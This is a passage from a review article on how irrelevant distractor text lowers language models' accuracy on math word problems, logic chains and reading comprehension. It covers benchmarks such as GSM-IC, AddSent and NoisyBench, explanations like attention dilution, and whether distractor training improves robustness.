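| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8 | 54.3 | 72.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B (reasoning) | 82.8 | 62.9 | 78.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B (reasoning) | 88.0 | 70.5 | 81.1 | 66.9 |

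Distractors lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on MSVAMP by almost 41 points. The reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points across the two sets, but they used about 3,100 tokens per problem, roughly five times as many as the standard models. Distractors also made their outputs longer, with Qwen 3 8B going from about 1,800 tokens to 3,500 on MSVAMP. Longer outputs alone don't prevent large losses, though, since Qwen 2.5 3B's output on that set also doubled, from 336 tokens to 710.

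Related-entity distractors were the most harmful, with error rates of 46 to 94 percent across the groups of models, compared with 24 to 81 percent for orthogonal attributes and 27 to 86 percent for null-effect events. This makes sense because the brother's kiwis, unlike a weight in grams, could be added to the count of Oliver's kiwis, so the solver has to keep track of whose they are.

The objection to GSM-NoOp may apply to DistractMath-BN too. GPT-4.1 checked that each distractor left the answer unchanged, and then a native Bangla speaker with mathematical training reviewed it. The final benchmark includes 3,685 of a possible 3,750 problems (three versions of 1,250), or 98 percent. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, only 12 percent of clauses passed the audit. That audit was stricter, since a clause can leave the correct answer unchanged and still lead a sensible reader to use it. DistractMath-BN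 probably contains some clauses that the stricter audit would have rejected, although an event that the problem itself cancels should be clearly irrelevant.

Al Nazi and colleagues tested these distractors in Bangla but not in English, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from models reading Bangla less well. With distractors, GPT-4.1 scored 64.9 percent on MGSM and 63.2 percent on MSVAMP, below the much smaller Qwen 3 8B, but there is no GPT-4.1 score on the Bangla problems without distractors, so we can't calculate how much accuracy it lost.

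### A hundred irrelevant rules

In formal logic, models can cope with far more irrelevant material. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave sixteen open-weight models a four-step proof: if X0 then X1, if X1 then X2, and so on up to X4. They told each model that X0 is true and asked whether X4 is true. Among these rules they scattered 1 to 128 unrelated ones, such as "if Y0 then Y1". They replaced the names with random strings so that a model couldn't use their alphabetical order. Each model answered 20 different prompts at each number of rules.

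Six of the sixteen models, including Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20B and Gemma 3 27B, scored 100 percent even with 128 irrelevant rules. Three others fell to 80 percent at that level. Llama 3.1 8B was already at 90 percent with 32 rules, and DeepSeek-R1 14B did worst, with 65 percent at 64 rules. Islam and colleagues stopped testing most models once a score fell below 95 percent, so they did not test either of these two with 128 rules. DeepSeek-R1 14B answered 13 of 20 prompts correctly, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 43 to 82 percent. One of its seven failures was an output without a readable answer.

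The perfect scores need some caution because the correct answer in this test is always "True", so a model that ignored the rules and always gave that answer would also score 100 percent. Results from another part of the benchmark, where one rule contradicts the chain and the expected answer is "Indeterminate", suggest that some models come close to doing this. Gemma 3 27B never answered "Indeterminate" in 320 attempts, and the instruction-tuned models as a group usually answered "True". The result for gpt-oss-20B is more convincing because it detected 72.5 percent of the contradictions and still made no mistakes with 128 irrelevant rules. A fairer test would include chains with a missing link, where "True" is wrong.

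### Why the losses differ so much

The gap between these results seems to depend mostly on the kind of distractor and little on the number. A single clause about small kiwis or donated bread fits the story and looks like a number to use in the arithmetic. The irrelevant logic rules share no names with the relevant ones, so a solver can start at X0 and look for the next rule that mentions the same string, without judging whether a rule matters. GSM-IC's template sentences lie between these two kinds, and its on-topic sentences did more harm than its off-topic ones.

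Model size has a less consistent effect. Weak models have fewer points to lose, so it is useful to compare the share of its clean score that each model keeps, which Shi and colleagues call normalized accuracy. On GSM-NoOp, measured against GSM-Symbolic, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models kept 39 percent with 2 billion parameters, 28 percent with 9 billion and 34 percent with 27 billion. GPT-4o kept 66 percent, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, kept 83 percent. In Bangla, Gemma 3 improved with size on MSVAMP, from 47 percent at 4 billion parameters to 67 percent at 12 billion, but Qwen 3 4B, a reasoning model a third the size of the larger Gemma, kept 81 percent. Training a model to reason at length thus seems to help more than making it bigger, at least on word problems. On the logic tests, however, a reasoning model had the lowest score.

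There is little evidence on current frontier models. Islam and colleagues tested none, and the strongest model in the Bangla study was GPT-4.1. The most capable model in any of these tests is Claude Opus 4.6, in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*. There seem to be no published results for newer frontier models on word problems with irrelevant clauses.

A problem's depth, the number of steps it takes, has the weakest effect in these studies. With the step-by-step example, Codex solved 73.5 percent of GSM-IC's two-step problems and 70.8 percent of the longer ones, although its accuracy dropped more clearly from four steps on. When the example was split into subproblems, Codex solved 74.9 percent of the two-step problems and 81.5 percent of the longer ones. In the logic benchmark, most models could follow a chain of 128 steps almost perfectly when there were no irrelevant rules. Unlike GSM-DC, Yang and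 colleagues' set of graph-based problems, none of these tests was designed to vary depth and distractors together on problems where the two are hard to tell apart.

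## Why do distractors mislead models, and why could training noise matter?

Irrelevant text could change a model's answers in at least three ways. The model may select material because it resembles the question. It may have learned from its training problems that nearly every number is needed. Or, when there are many items, the part of the network that picks out information may not focus enough on the relevant ones. All three can happen at once, but they lead to different advice about how much noise to put into training.

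### Surface similarity

Pandia and Ettinger (2021), in *Sorting through the noise*, tested pre-trained models without fine-tuning them, so the results show what pre-training alone produces. Each item states a fact about an imaginary person and ends in a blank: "Sebastian lives in France. The capital of Sebastian's country is ___." A model passes if it gives "Paris" a higher probability than any other capital in the set. They used only items that all eight models passed in this simple form, so later failures can't come from not knowing the capital.

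They then added up to three distractors. Some were related to the fact or the answer, such as "Rowan lives in Indonesia" or "Rowan lives in Jakarta". Others were unrelated, such as "Rowan drives a car". In a second version, the distractors described Sebastian himself and might say, for example, that he had visited Indonesia.

The first related distractor, another country or capital, sharply lowered the probability of "Paris", and further ones changed it little. A couple of models became more accurate with more distractors, perhaps because they had learned to give less weight to lists. With unrelated distractors, the probability fell gradually as their number grew.

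The position of the distractors also mattered. When the question was about the person mentioned last, so that the distractors came before the relevant fact, the sudden drop disappeared in every model except the smallest GPT-2. The models seem to have relied on a word's meaning and on its place after a person's name, which are usually good cues in ordinary text. The most robust model, the large version of RoBERTa, was also pre-trained on more data than the others, which Pandia and Ettinger suggest as a likely reason for its robustness. All eight models have at most about 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

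Surface similarity explains which distractors do harm, but it is little help in deciding how many to train on. If the relevant sentence in every training example is also the one that most resembles the question, a model can succeed by resemblance alone. Adding distractors that closely resemble the question removes this shortcut, while random sentences leave it in place no matter how many are added. On this account, the kind of distractor in training should matter more than the quantity.

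### A learned base rate

A model trained on word problems whose solutions use nearly every stated number can do well by using every number. Bayes' rule shows how strong the expectation that a number is relevant can be. Once the model has seen a cue in the wording, the odds that a number is relevant are the odds before the cue multiplied by the share of relevant numbers that have the cue, divided by the share of irrelevant numbers that have it.

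Suppose 95 percent of the numbers in the training problems are relevant, so the odds that a number is relevant are 95 to 5, or 19. A test problem mentions five kiwis that are smaller than average, and this kind of wording is four times as common with irrelevant numbers as with relevant ones. The wording lowers the odds to 19/4, a probability of 83 percent, so the model uses the number. If only half the training numbers had been relevant, the same problem and wording would have lowered the odds from 1 to 1/4, and the model would have ignored the number.

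Too much noise in training produces the reverse error. If only 5 percent of the training numbers are relevant, the starting odds that a number is relevant are 1 to 19. A cue that favours relevance 4 to 1 raises them only to 4 to 19, a probability of 17 percent. The model therefore leaves out a number it needs, even in a clean problem.

This calculation is only an illustration, because the 95 percent is an assumption and a real network doesn't have to combine its cues by Bayes' rule. But it does show why matching the noise level should matter most when distractors are hard to recognize. If a distractor is easy to recognize, with a cue that favours irrelevance 100 to 1, the odds that the number is relevant are 19 to 100 even after training at 95 percent, so the model ignores it anyway.

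A model could also learn different base rates of irrelevant information for different kinds of input. DROP passages contain many numbers that a given question doesn't need, while a typical grade-school problem contains few. A model trained on both might use the format to determine which base rate applies, and then it wouldn't need a training set with one particular noise level.

### Long reasoning that takes up distractors

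*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether models use everything they are given. The researchers asked trivial counting questions whose answer was always 2, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. They put one to five distractors between the description and the question, using mathematical statements in one set of 2,500 questions and snippets of Python code in another.

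They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they gave the model a token budget and told it to use all of it. In the natural setup, the model answered each question five times with no budget. They ranked each question's five answers by length, then compared the group of all the shortest answers with the group of all the second shortest, and so on. Every question appears once in each group, so the groups with longer answers don't contain more of the hard questions.

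When distractors are present, longer reasoning makes some models less accurate, but not all. With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect when it reasoned little, and fell to around 85 to 90 percent when it reasoned longer. In the natural setup with five distractors, DeepSeek R1 fell from 70 percent on its shortest answers to 30 percent on its longest, while OpenAI's o3 stayed near 100 percent. With Python distractors and set budgets, Opus 4 fell to about 80 percent, while o3 improved as it reasoned longer.

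Gema and colleagues also read the models' reasoning. The models often started on the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors. They tended to work through all the information in the prompt, as they would if they had learned a high base rate of relevant information. This is only weak support for that explanation, because the experiment didn't vary the training problems.

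Another of their experiments shows that examples can change what a model treats as relevant. Models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours correlated with grades at 0.73, while sleep and stress were much less informative. As Opus 4 reasoned longer without examples, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on the less informative facts. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, its predictions depended strongly on study hours at every reasoning budget. Solved examples made every model's predictions more accurate, although o3-mini's still got worse with longer reasoning.

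A model can also apply a learned method that doesn't fit because a problem looks familiar. One question gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, and then asks how many rooms there are. Models often began calculating the probability. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy on such questions in the controlled setup, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues think the extra text made the paradox harder to recognize.

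The harm from long reasoning didn't appear in the three models tested on the hardest kind of GSM-IC distractor, where outputs stayed below 1,000 tokens. GSM-IC's added sentences are simple facts, while the mathematical distractors in the counting task are harder than the question and give a model something to work on. Remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment also did little harm; the largest drop was about 2 points.

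In a comment on the forum post *inverse scaling in test time compute*, which summarizes the study, a reader suggests that longer reasoning might not cause the errors. A model that gets stuck on a question may both write more and answer wrongly. This is a good objection to the natural setup, because ranking the answers controls for the question but not for whether a particular attempt went badly. The objection therefore applies to DeepSeek R1's fall from 70 to 30 percent, which didn't appear in the controlled setup.

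The objection is less convincing for Claude. In the controlled setup, the researchers chose the budget and each data point averages all the answers under that budget, so getting stuck can't explain why answers were worse with larger budgets. The instruction to use every token might have pushed the model toward the distractors, but the Claude models also got worse with larger budgets when the prompt said they didn't have to use all the tokens.

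Difficulty may cause both longer answers and more errors, and results from two papers fit this idea. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with and without reasoning training write more on harder problems. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 312 long answers that the model R1-32B produced without a set budget. About 71 percent contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", and accuracy was 12 percent lower in those answers than in the rest.

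On the other hand, *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that accuracy would be higher if each answer stopped at the first point where it was correct. Stopping there can't lower accuracy, but the gain means that some answers reached the correct solution and then abandoned it. *Lost in the Noise* found that longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and model tested when distractors resembled the question, but only on some benchmarks without such distractors.

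Training a model to reason can make it more easily distracted, at least if the model takes images as input. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added true but irrelevant details to the images of 506 questions. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points, and five reasoning models built from it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 points, and its reasoning version lost 4.0. When the images were blurred or otherwise degraded, the reasoning models were about as robust as the models they were built from.

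In each comparison, the two models share an architecture, so the difference must come from their later training. On the Bangla word problems, by contrast, the reasoning models kept more of their accuracy than most other models. Reasoning training may help a model check relevance in some tasks and give it more chances to use irrelevant details in others.

### Diluted attention

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, selects information with components called attention heads. A head scores each item in the input, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. This conversion, called softmax, makes an item's weight proportional to e raised to the power of its score. The head then uses the weights to average the items' contents.

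Suppose one relevant item scores d points higher than each of n distractors, which all have the same score. Its weight is then

e^d / (e^d + n).

If d = 5, the relevant item has a weight of 0.94 among 10 distractors, 0.83 among 30 and 0.13 among 1,000. The distractors take a larger share of the total weight as their number grows, even though no individual distractor becomes more misleading.

This calculation is also only an illustration. A real model has many heads in many layers, its distractors don't all score the same, and the relevant information may be spread over several items. But Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that attention must eventually spread out under these conditions:

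- The input items come from a finite vocabulary.
- The network consists of feedforward layers, which process each item separately, and softmax attention layers, and its operations are continuous.
- The softmax temperature, a number that divides the scores before the conversion, is above zero.
- The head attends to all the items, not just to a fixed number of nearby ones.

Under these conditions, the scores stay within fixed limits however long the input gets. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by δ and the temperature is θ, no item's weight can exceed e^(δ/θ)/n, where n is now the total number of items. Every weight therefore approaches zero as n grows.

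The length at which this becomes a problem depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores in Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average across heads was 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the 7-billion-parameter one. At a temperature of 1, a difference of 5.69 allows one token among 4,000 a weight of at most about 7 percent. But in one head of the smaller model the difference was 14.78, which is large enough that the bound is no constraint at this length, so some heads can still concentrate on a single token among thousands.

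Dilution doesn't explain why one added sentence can do so much harm, because with d = 5 and a single distractor, the relevant item keeps more than 99 percent of the weight. Dilution matters with few distractors only if they score almost as high as the relevant item, which surface similarity might cause. If d falls to 2, the relevant item's weight among ten distractors is 0.42, lower than the 0.60 it has among a hundred when d is 5. The gradual decline that Pandia and Ettinger found with unrelated distractors fits dilution, but explaining the sudden drop with the first related one requires similarity as well.

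The attention account gives a reason to train on more noise than the test contains. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. On those sets, the head concentrated on the correct item, but its weights became more equal as the researchers doubled the set size. Training on larger sets might lead a head to learn a larger d, which would also help on smaller sets. A d of about 9.6 is needed to give the relevant item a weight of 0.94 among 1,000 distractors. With the same d, its weight among 10 distractors is above 0.999.

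This is the idea behind the coverage hypothesis, which holds that training at or above the highest noise expected at test also prepares a model for lower levels. Training at high noise may have a drawback, however. Veličković and colleagues show that widely separated scores require large values in the network's parameters or inputs, and warn that forcing the parameters to be large encourages overfitting, which makes the wrong item more likely to get the highest score.

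### A grid that can tell them apart

The base-rate account predicts that a model does worse when its training is either cleaner or noisier than the test, which is the matching hypothesis. The attention account predicts harm only when training is cleaner than the test. A train–test grid can distinguish the two predictions. An experimenter trains a copy of the same model at each of several noise levels and tests every copy at every level. Each row is a training level and each column a test level, so the matched cells lie on the diagonal.

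The next table shows such a grid for the base-rate illustration, under the assumption that the cue is correct for 80 percent of relevant numbers and 80 percent of irrelevant ones. This gives the same 4-to-1 ratio as before. The cells show the percentage of numbers that the model correctly uses or ignores.

| Irrelevant numbers in training | Test: 5% irrelevant | 50% irrelevant | 95% irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
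| 5% | 95 | 50 | 5 |
| 50% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 95% | 5 | 50 | 95 |

The model in the top row uses every number, the one in the middle row follows the cue, and the one in the bottom row ignores every number. The best result in each column is on the diagonal.

For the attention illustration, suppose training raises d just enough to give the relevant item a weight of 0.90 at the training noise level. Each cell shows that item's weight at test.

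| Distractors in training | Test: 10 distractors | 100 distractors | 1,000 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Here the bottom row has the best result in every column, but real results are unlikely to be this tidy. Scores might rise until training noise is slightly heavier than test noise and then fall, which would support a weaker version of coverage.

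Comparisons should stay within a column. Noisier tests are usually harder for every model, so a comparison along a row mixes the effect of training with the difficulty of the test. The most informative cells are below the diagonal, where training was noisier than the test. Above the diagonal, both hypotheses predict poor results. A study that trains one model on clean inputs and another on distractors, then tests both only on noisy inputs, can show that distractor training helps, but not whether the training noise should match the test noise or exceed it.

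Even a full grid can give misleading results if its rows differ in more than noise. If noisier training inputs are also longer, the model also gets practice with length. If noisy examples replace clean ones in a mixed training set, a lower score on clean tests may come from having fewer clean examples. The noise levels also need to vary along the same dimension in training and test. Since neighbouring cells may differ by only a point or two, each row needs several training runs with different random starting points.

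The base-rate grid also shows that matching the training level to the test level isn't always the best choice in practice. If the test level is unknown, training at 50 percent guarantees 80 percent correct in this example, while training at either extreme could give 95 percent or 5 percent.

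## Does training with distractors make models robust?

A model trained on distractors learns to ignore the kind it has seen, but it can fail when the distractors change slightly. Jia and Liang found this when they retrained BiDAF, one of the reading systems that their AddSent sentences had misled. They trained one copy on the original examples alone and another on the original examples plus versions with a distractor added. A program wrote these distractors, and Jia and Liang left them uncorrected because paying crowdworkers to correct one for every training question would have cost too much.

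The retrained copy had an F1 of 70.4 on AddSent, compared with 34.8 for the other copy, and lost only 0.7 points on clean paragraphs (75.1 against 75.8). Jia and Liang then changed the test superficially, putting the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph instead of the end and using different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". On this version the retrained copy scored 39.2, hardly better than the other copy's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers in its training data. Because both changes were made at once, the results don't show which shortcut mattered more.

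### Removing the shortcuts

Wang and Bansal separated the two in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. Their method, AddSentDiverse, puts the distractor at a random position in the paragraph and draws the fake answer from SQuAD's training answers, so the fake answer to a question about a place can be any other place in the dataset. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF on data in which one example in five was adversarial. The table shows F1 scores.

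| Training data | Clean | Distractor at end | At start | At random place | At start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| Plus AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| Plus AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The system trained on AddSent lost almost 28 points when the distractor sentence was moved to the start, and another 5 when the fake answers were changed as well, so position was the main shortcut. Fake answers mattered a little even when training varied the position. A system trained with a fixed set of them lost 3.7 points when the test used new ones, while a system trained with varied ones lost 0.4.

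The system seems to have learned in some detail where distractors appear. When the distractor was always the third sentence in training, F1 was 75.5 with the test distractor at the end and 72.8 with it at the start. When it was always the sixth sentence, the scores were 77.7 and 64.4. Wang and Bansal had predicted this pattern because SQuAD paragraphs are short, so a distractor placed sixth is often at or near the end, and the system trains on few distractors near the start.

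Varied training lowered the score on clean paragraphs by 1.2 points, and on plain AddSent the system did slightly worse than one trained on that attack. Wang and Bansal recovered most of the loss by marking each word of the question and paragraph to show whether the other text contained a synonym or antonym of it, according to WordNet. With these markers and AddSentDiverse training, F1 was 84.5 on clean paragraphs and 78.9 on AddSent. Without distractor training, the markers did little, and F1 on AddSent was only 44.6. Ordinary SQuAD questions probably do too little to teach a system to use antonyms. But AddSent uses WordNet antonyms to alter questions, so the markers suit this attack and may help less against others.

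Most of the remaining errors on AddSent were unrelated to the distractor. The final system made 88 of them on questions that it also got wrong on clean paragraphs, and it chose an answer from the distractor in 46. The system does repair the problem that Jia and Liang found, but the repair is limited because all the test distractors still come from AddSent's way of altering a question.

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) applies the same principle to instructions. Each training example appears in several versions, with one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data. A marked block identifies the instruction to carry out, and the correct output is the same in every version. A model that chooses an instruction by its position or commanding wording will therefore get many examples wrong.

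### Several distractors, and missing answers

Maharana and Bansal (2020), in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, inserted several AddSentDiverse sentences into the same paragraph, each at a random position. They tested RoBERTa on a later version of SQuAD that also includes questions the paragraph doesn't answer. F1 was 81.2 on clean paragraphs, 65.5 with one distractor, 45.3 with two and 43.5 with three.

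They then trained the model further on every original example plus one altered copy of it. They chose each alteration at random from a mixture that included one or more distractors, as well as reworded questions and paragraphs without the answer. F1 with two distractors rose from 45.3 to 79.4. With one distractor it rose only from 65.5 to 68.0, which is odd because one distractor had been the easier test before.

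A model trained with only one distractor at a time scored an F1 of 76.5 when tested with two, so training didn't need to include pairs of distractors. The model improved little on reworded questions (43.7 to 45.2), and it got worse when the paragraph had a distractor but no longer contained the answer (77.8 to 70.9). The correct output is then "no answer", but the distractor still contains a phrase that looks like an answer. Training against distractors can thus make a model worse at detecting that the evidence is missing, which is common when a search returns the wrong passages.

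The mixed training lowered F1 on clean paragraphs from 81.2 to 78.8. To avoid this, Maharana and Bansal used an optimization program that adjusts how often each alteration appears to maximize F1 on clean development questions. This raised clean F1 to 81.7, slightly above the original 81.2. When they instead optimized for the score on a different dataset, models trained only on SQuAD questions also improved on that dataset, from 36.0 to 41.0 on TriviaQA and from 45.0 to 49.0 on NewsQA. The mixtures can contain rewordings as well as distractors, so it isn't clear how much of these gains is due to the distractors.

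### Irrelevant variables in word problems

In *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024), Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues tried distractor training on arithmetic. Their dataset, ProbleMathic, contains ordinary word problems and versions with irrelevant variables. For the training problems, a language model wrote the additions under three rules:

- A new variable must not be related to the existing ones or derived from them.
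- It must not have the same physical unit as any of them.
- The new text must not give any further number about an existing variable.

In one problem, a store has 600 bags of dog food and 327 bags of cat food, and the question is how many more bags of dog food it has. The added text gives weights in kilograms. The worked solution explains that the weight isn't relevant, lists the two numbers that are, and then subtracts. The training data therefore show how to separate relevant numbers from irrelevant ones, which a final answer alone wouldn't do.

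The generated problems didn't always follow the rules. Two of the researchers graded 310 of them. In about half, the additions were irrelevant in the intended way, and in another 27 percent they were close to the topic or shared a unit but did no harm. In 18 percent they gave away a step of the solution, and in 6 percent they changed the correct answer. The team removed the worst problems it found, but it had graded only a tenth of the generated problems, so some training problems probably still had wrong answers.

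The researchers wrote the test distractors by hand, and some are harder than the rules allow. For example, one question is about the sugar Victor used for brownies, and its distractor gives the amount of sugar he used for cookies, measured in the same scoops.

Nine models were tested without fine-tuning. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with 93.7 percent on clean problems and 78.6 percent on altered ones, a relative drop of 16 percent. Qwen-1.5 had the largest relative drop, 42 percent, from 73.4 percent to 42.9 percent. The paper gives an average relative drop of about 26 percent, although the nine drops it lists average closer to 29 percent. Some of the drop may not be due to the distractors, because the clean and altered sets can't be exact pairs. The published percentages for one-step problems fit 80 clean problems and 61 altered ones.

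The fine-tuning experiments used three smaller models. Each was trained on either clean or altered problems, separately for problems with one operation and problems with several. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | Clean test: trained on clean | trained on altered | Altered test: trained on clean | trained on altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step: Llama-2 7B | 56.3 | 60.0 | 42.6 | 50.8 |
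| One step: Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 41.3 | 36.1 | 50.8 |
| One step: Llama-2 13B | 72.5 | 68.8 | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| Several steps: Llama-2 7B | 26.9 | 28.7 | 22.0 | 28.4 |
| Several steps: Mistral 7B | 30.6 | 25.7 | 22.9 | 27.6 |
| Several steps: Llama-2 13B | 20.4 | 28.7 | 19.3 | 29.4 |

*Cutting Through the Noise* reports that training with distractors gives a gain of about 8 percent on altered problems. The gain is in percentage points and is measured against fine-tuning on clean problems, not against no fine-tuning. The scores in the table give an average gain closer to 7 points. There are only 61 altered one-step problems, so a gain of 8 points on them is about five problems. On clean tests, scores changed by an average of −0.4 points for one-step problems and +1.8 for the rest, but individual models moved by up to 4 and 8 points respectively, so these averages don't show that the training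 leaves performance on clean problems unharmed.

A third set-up, which combined the clean and altered problems, gave almost none of the benefit. Mistral, for instance, reached only 38.5 percent on altered one-step problems. This is hard to reconcile with the reading-comprehension results, where mixing altered examples into the clean ones worked well.

There is little evidence that the gains transfer to other datasets. The team applied its method to MultiArith, another set of word problems, and fine-tuned new copies of the models on the altered problems. Accuracy on altered MultiArith problems was 7 to 14 points higher than after training on clean ones, and accuracy on clean problems changed by +0.8, +1.9 and −4.5 points. So the method of making training data works on a second dataset, but the team did not test models trained on ProbleMathic on MultiArith. On GSM-8K-Adv, an altered version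 of GSM8K, the team tested only models without fine-tuning, most of which lost 2 to 6 points. In a 2025 version of the paper, Anantheswaran and colleagues report losses of up to 24 percent on this set, and again a gain of about 8 percent from fine-tuning, this time with Qwen-2 and Mistral.

Models may also make such gains without distractors being added to their training data. Al Nazi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 on problems with an average of 0.21 distractors, all there by chance, while their Bangla test problems had an average of 2.7. Their method, DAGGER, has the model write out a graph of the problem's quantities and label each one as relevant or as a distractor. A program then calculates the answer from the graph. Distractors lowered the trained 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 14.4 points on MGSM and 12.0 on MSVAMP, compared with 22.5 and 23.6 for the original model reasoning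 step by step. The trained model was also more accurate on clean problems.

But the original 12-billion-parameter model lost only about 13 points on each set when prompted to produce the same kind of graph. The smaller loss therefore seems to come from having to label every quantity, while the training raised accuracy with and without distractors. The method helped the 4-billion-parameter model less, and that model still lost 23 and 27 points after training.

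### NoisyBench

The largest test of distractor training on reasoning models is in *Lost in the Noise* (January 2026). It begins with a benchmark, NoisyBench, which has 2,766 questions from 11 datasets:

- SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique ask questions about retrieved documents.
- BBEH-Mini, AIME25 and GPQA-Diamond test logic, competition mathematics and graduate-level science.
- Two sets of questions about self-awareness and survival instinct, together with BBQ, which measures social bias, make up an "alignment" group.
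- The retail and airline parts of TauBench have the model use tools to serve customers.

Each question comes in four versions. One is clean, one adds 100 random documents, one adds 20 random conversations between users and chatbots, and one adds a "hard negative", which looks relevant but doesn't help. The three retrieval datasets already include hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them for most of the other datasets, and automatic checks removed any that changed or revealed the answer.

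All seven models in the benchmark had a lower average score with every type of distractor, and hard negatives usually lowered it the most. The headline figure is a drop of 80.6 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The drop is this large because the paper uses the harmonic mean, which gives low scores great weight, and the model's score on TauBench's retail tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With the ordinary mean, the drop is 45 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop likewise shrinks from 38 percent to 29 percent.

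These drops are smaller but still large, and they vary a lot between tasks. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.3 to 37.4 on Musique but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on AIME25. Giving models tools such as a retriever and a calculator raised accuracy on clean questions but lowered it on noisy ones, possibly because an early mistake about what is relevant affects every later step.

The researchers also sorted question-distractor pairs into five groups by how similar the distractor was to the question. In the groups with greater similarity, the models did worse and wrote more reasoning. They didn't write more when the distractor was longer, so the extra reasoning isn't just a response to more text. The models may be checking whether a plausible distractor matters. But each group can include all three types of distractor, and hard negatives presumably fill the groups with the greatest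 similarity, so some other property of hard negatives could also explain the trend.

In a separate check, Qwen3-4B paid much more attention to the distractor's tokens when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is consistent with distractors causing errors by drawing the model's attention, but a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong might also return to them more often.

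### Imitation against reward

For training, the researchers built NoisyInstruct from a general collection of questions that NVIDIA released for training models. An example can include a distractor, a hint, both or neither. The hint is a short encyclopedia-style text, written by a language model, with useful background but not the answer.

They compared several ways of using these data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a given output, here the answer and the useful reference text. In reinforcement learning, it writes several outputs of its own for each question, a second model grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. One version rewards only correct answers in the right format. The other adds the rationale-aware reward (RARE):

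1. While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the information it considers useful between a pair of reference tags.
2. A judge model compares this text with the known useful reference.
3. The model gets an extra reward if they match and none if they don't.

The next table gives scores with hard negatives, as ordinary means over the 11 datasets, calculated from the paper's individual results.

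| | No training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward for answers | Answers plus RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.3 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse. *Lost in the Noise* attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples damages abilities a model already has. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate text it didn't write, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own outputs and so may change it less. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show whether the damage comes from the distractors or from this kind of fine-tuning in general. Fine-tuning another copy of each model on the same questions without distractors would separate the two.

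The paper says that rewarding correct answers alone helps only marginally, and gives a good reason for this. A model can reach the right answer from memory, or by luck after following the distractor, and still get the full reward. When it fails, the reward doesn't show whether it lacked knowledge or used the wrong text. RARE rewards the reasoning that leads to the answer, and the share of reasoning that followed distractors fell during training with it.

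The scores only partly support this account. Rewarding answers barely improved Qwen3-30B but produced most of the improvement in the two smaller models. RARE then added about 2 to 3 points to each model's score. This gain is consistent but smaller than the paper's relative figures suggest (up to 306 percent over the untrained model, again using the harmonic mean).

The Qwen baseline is also puzzling. On AIME25 with hard negatives, Qwen3-4B scored 14.4 before training and 25.5 after training with RARE. But in the main benchmark, what the paper describes as the same model scored 59.3 on the same test. Some of the gain may therefore be recovery from a poor starting set-up.

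Although the researchers found little similarity between the texts in NoisyInstruct and NoisyBench, they made both sets of hard negatives with the same procedure. Models could therefore learn to recognize a shared style of distractor, the problem Jia and Liang found. The retrieval datasets are a fairer test, since their hard negatives come from elsewhere. On those three datasets, training with RARE raised the mean score from 26.5 to 29.7 for Qwen3-4B, from 18.4 to 32.7 for the Llama model and from 48.3 to 53.2 for Qwen3-30B, so the models didn't just learn to recognize one style. For the Llama model, however, rewarding answers alone led to a higher mean score of 36.1.

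Training with RARE also raised accuracy on the clean versions of the 11 datasets. The researchers think this is because NoisyInstruct includes clean examples and because learning to ignore distractors helps a model read the relevant text. Since accuracy rose on clean questions too, some of the improvement on noisy questions may be general improvement at the tasks, which the model would have gained without distractors in its training.

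## Where does the claim that noise levels should match come from?

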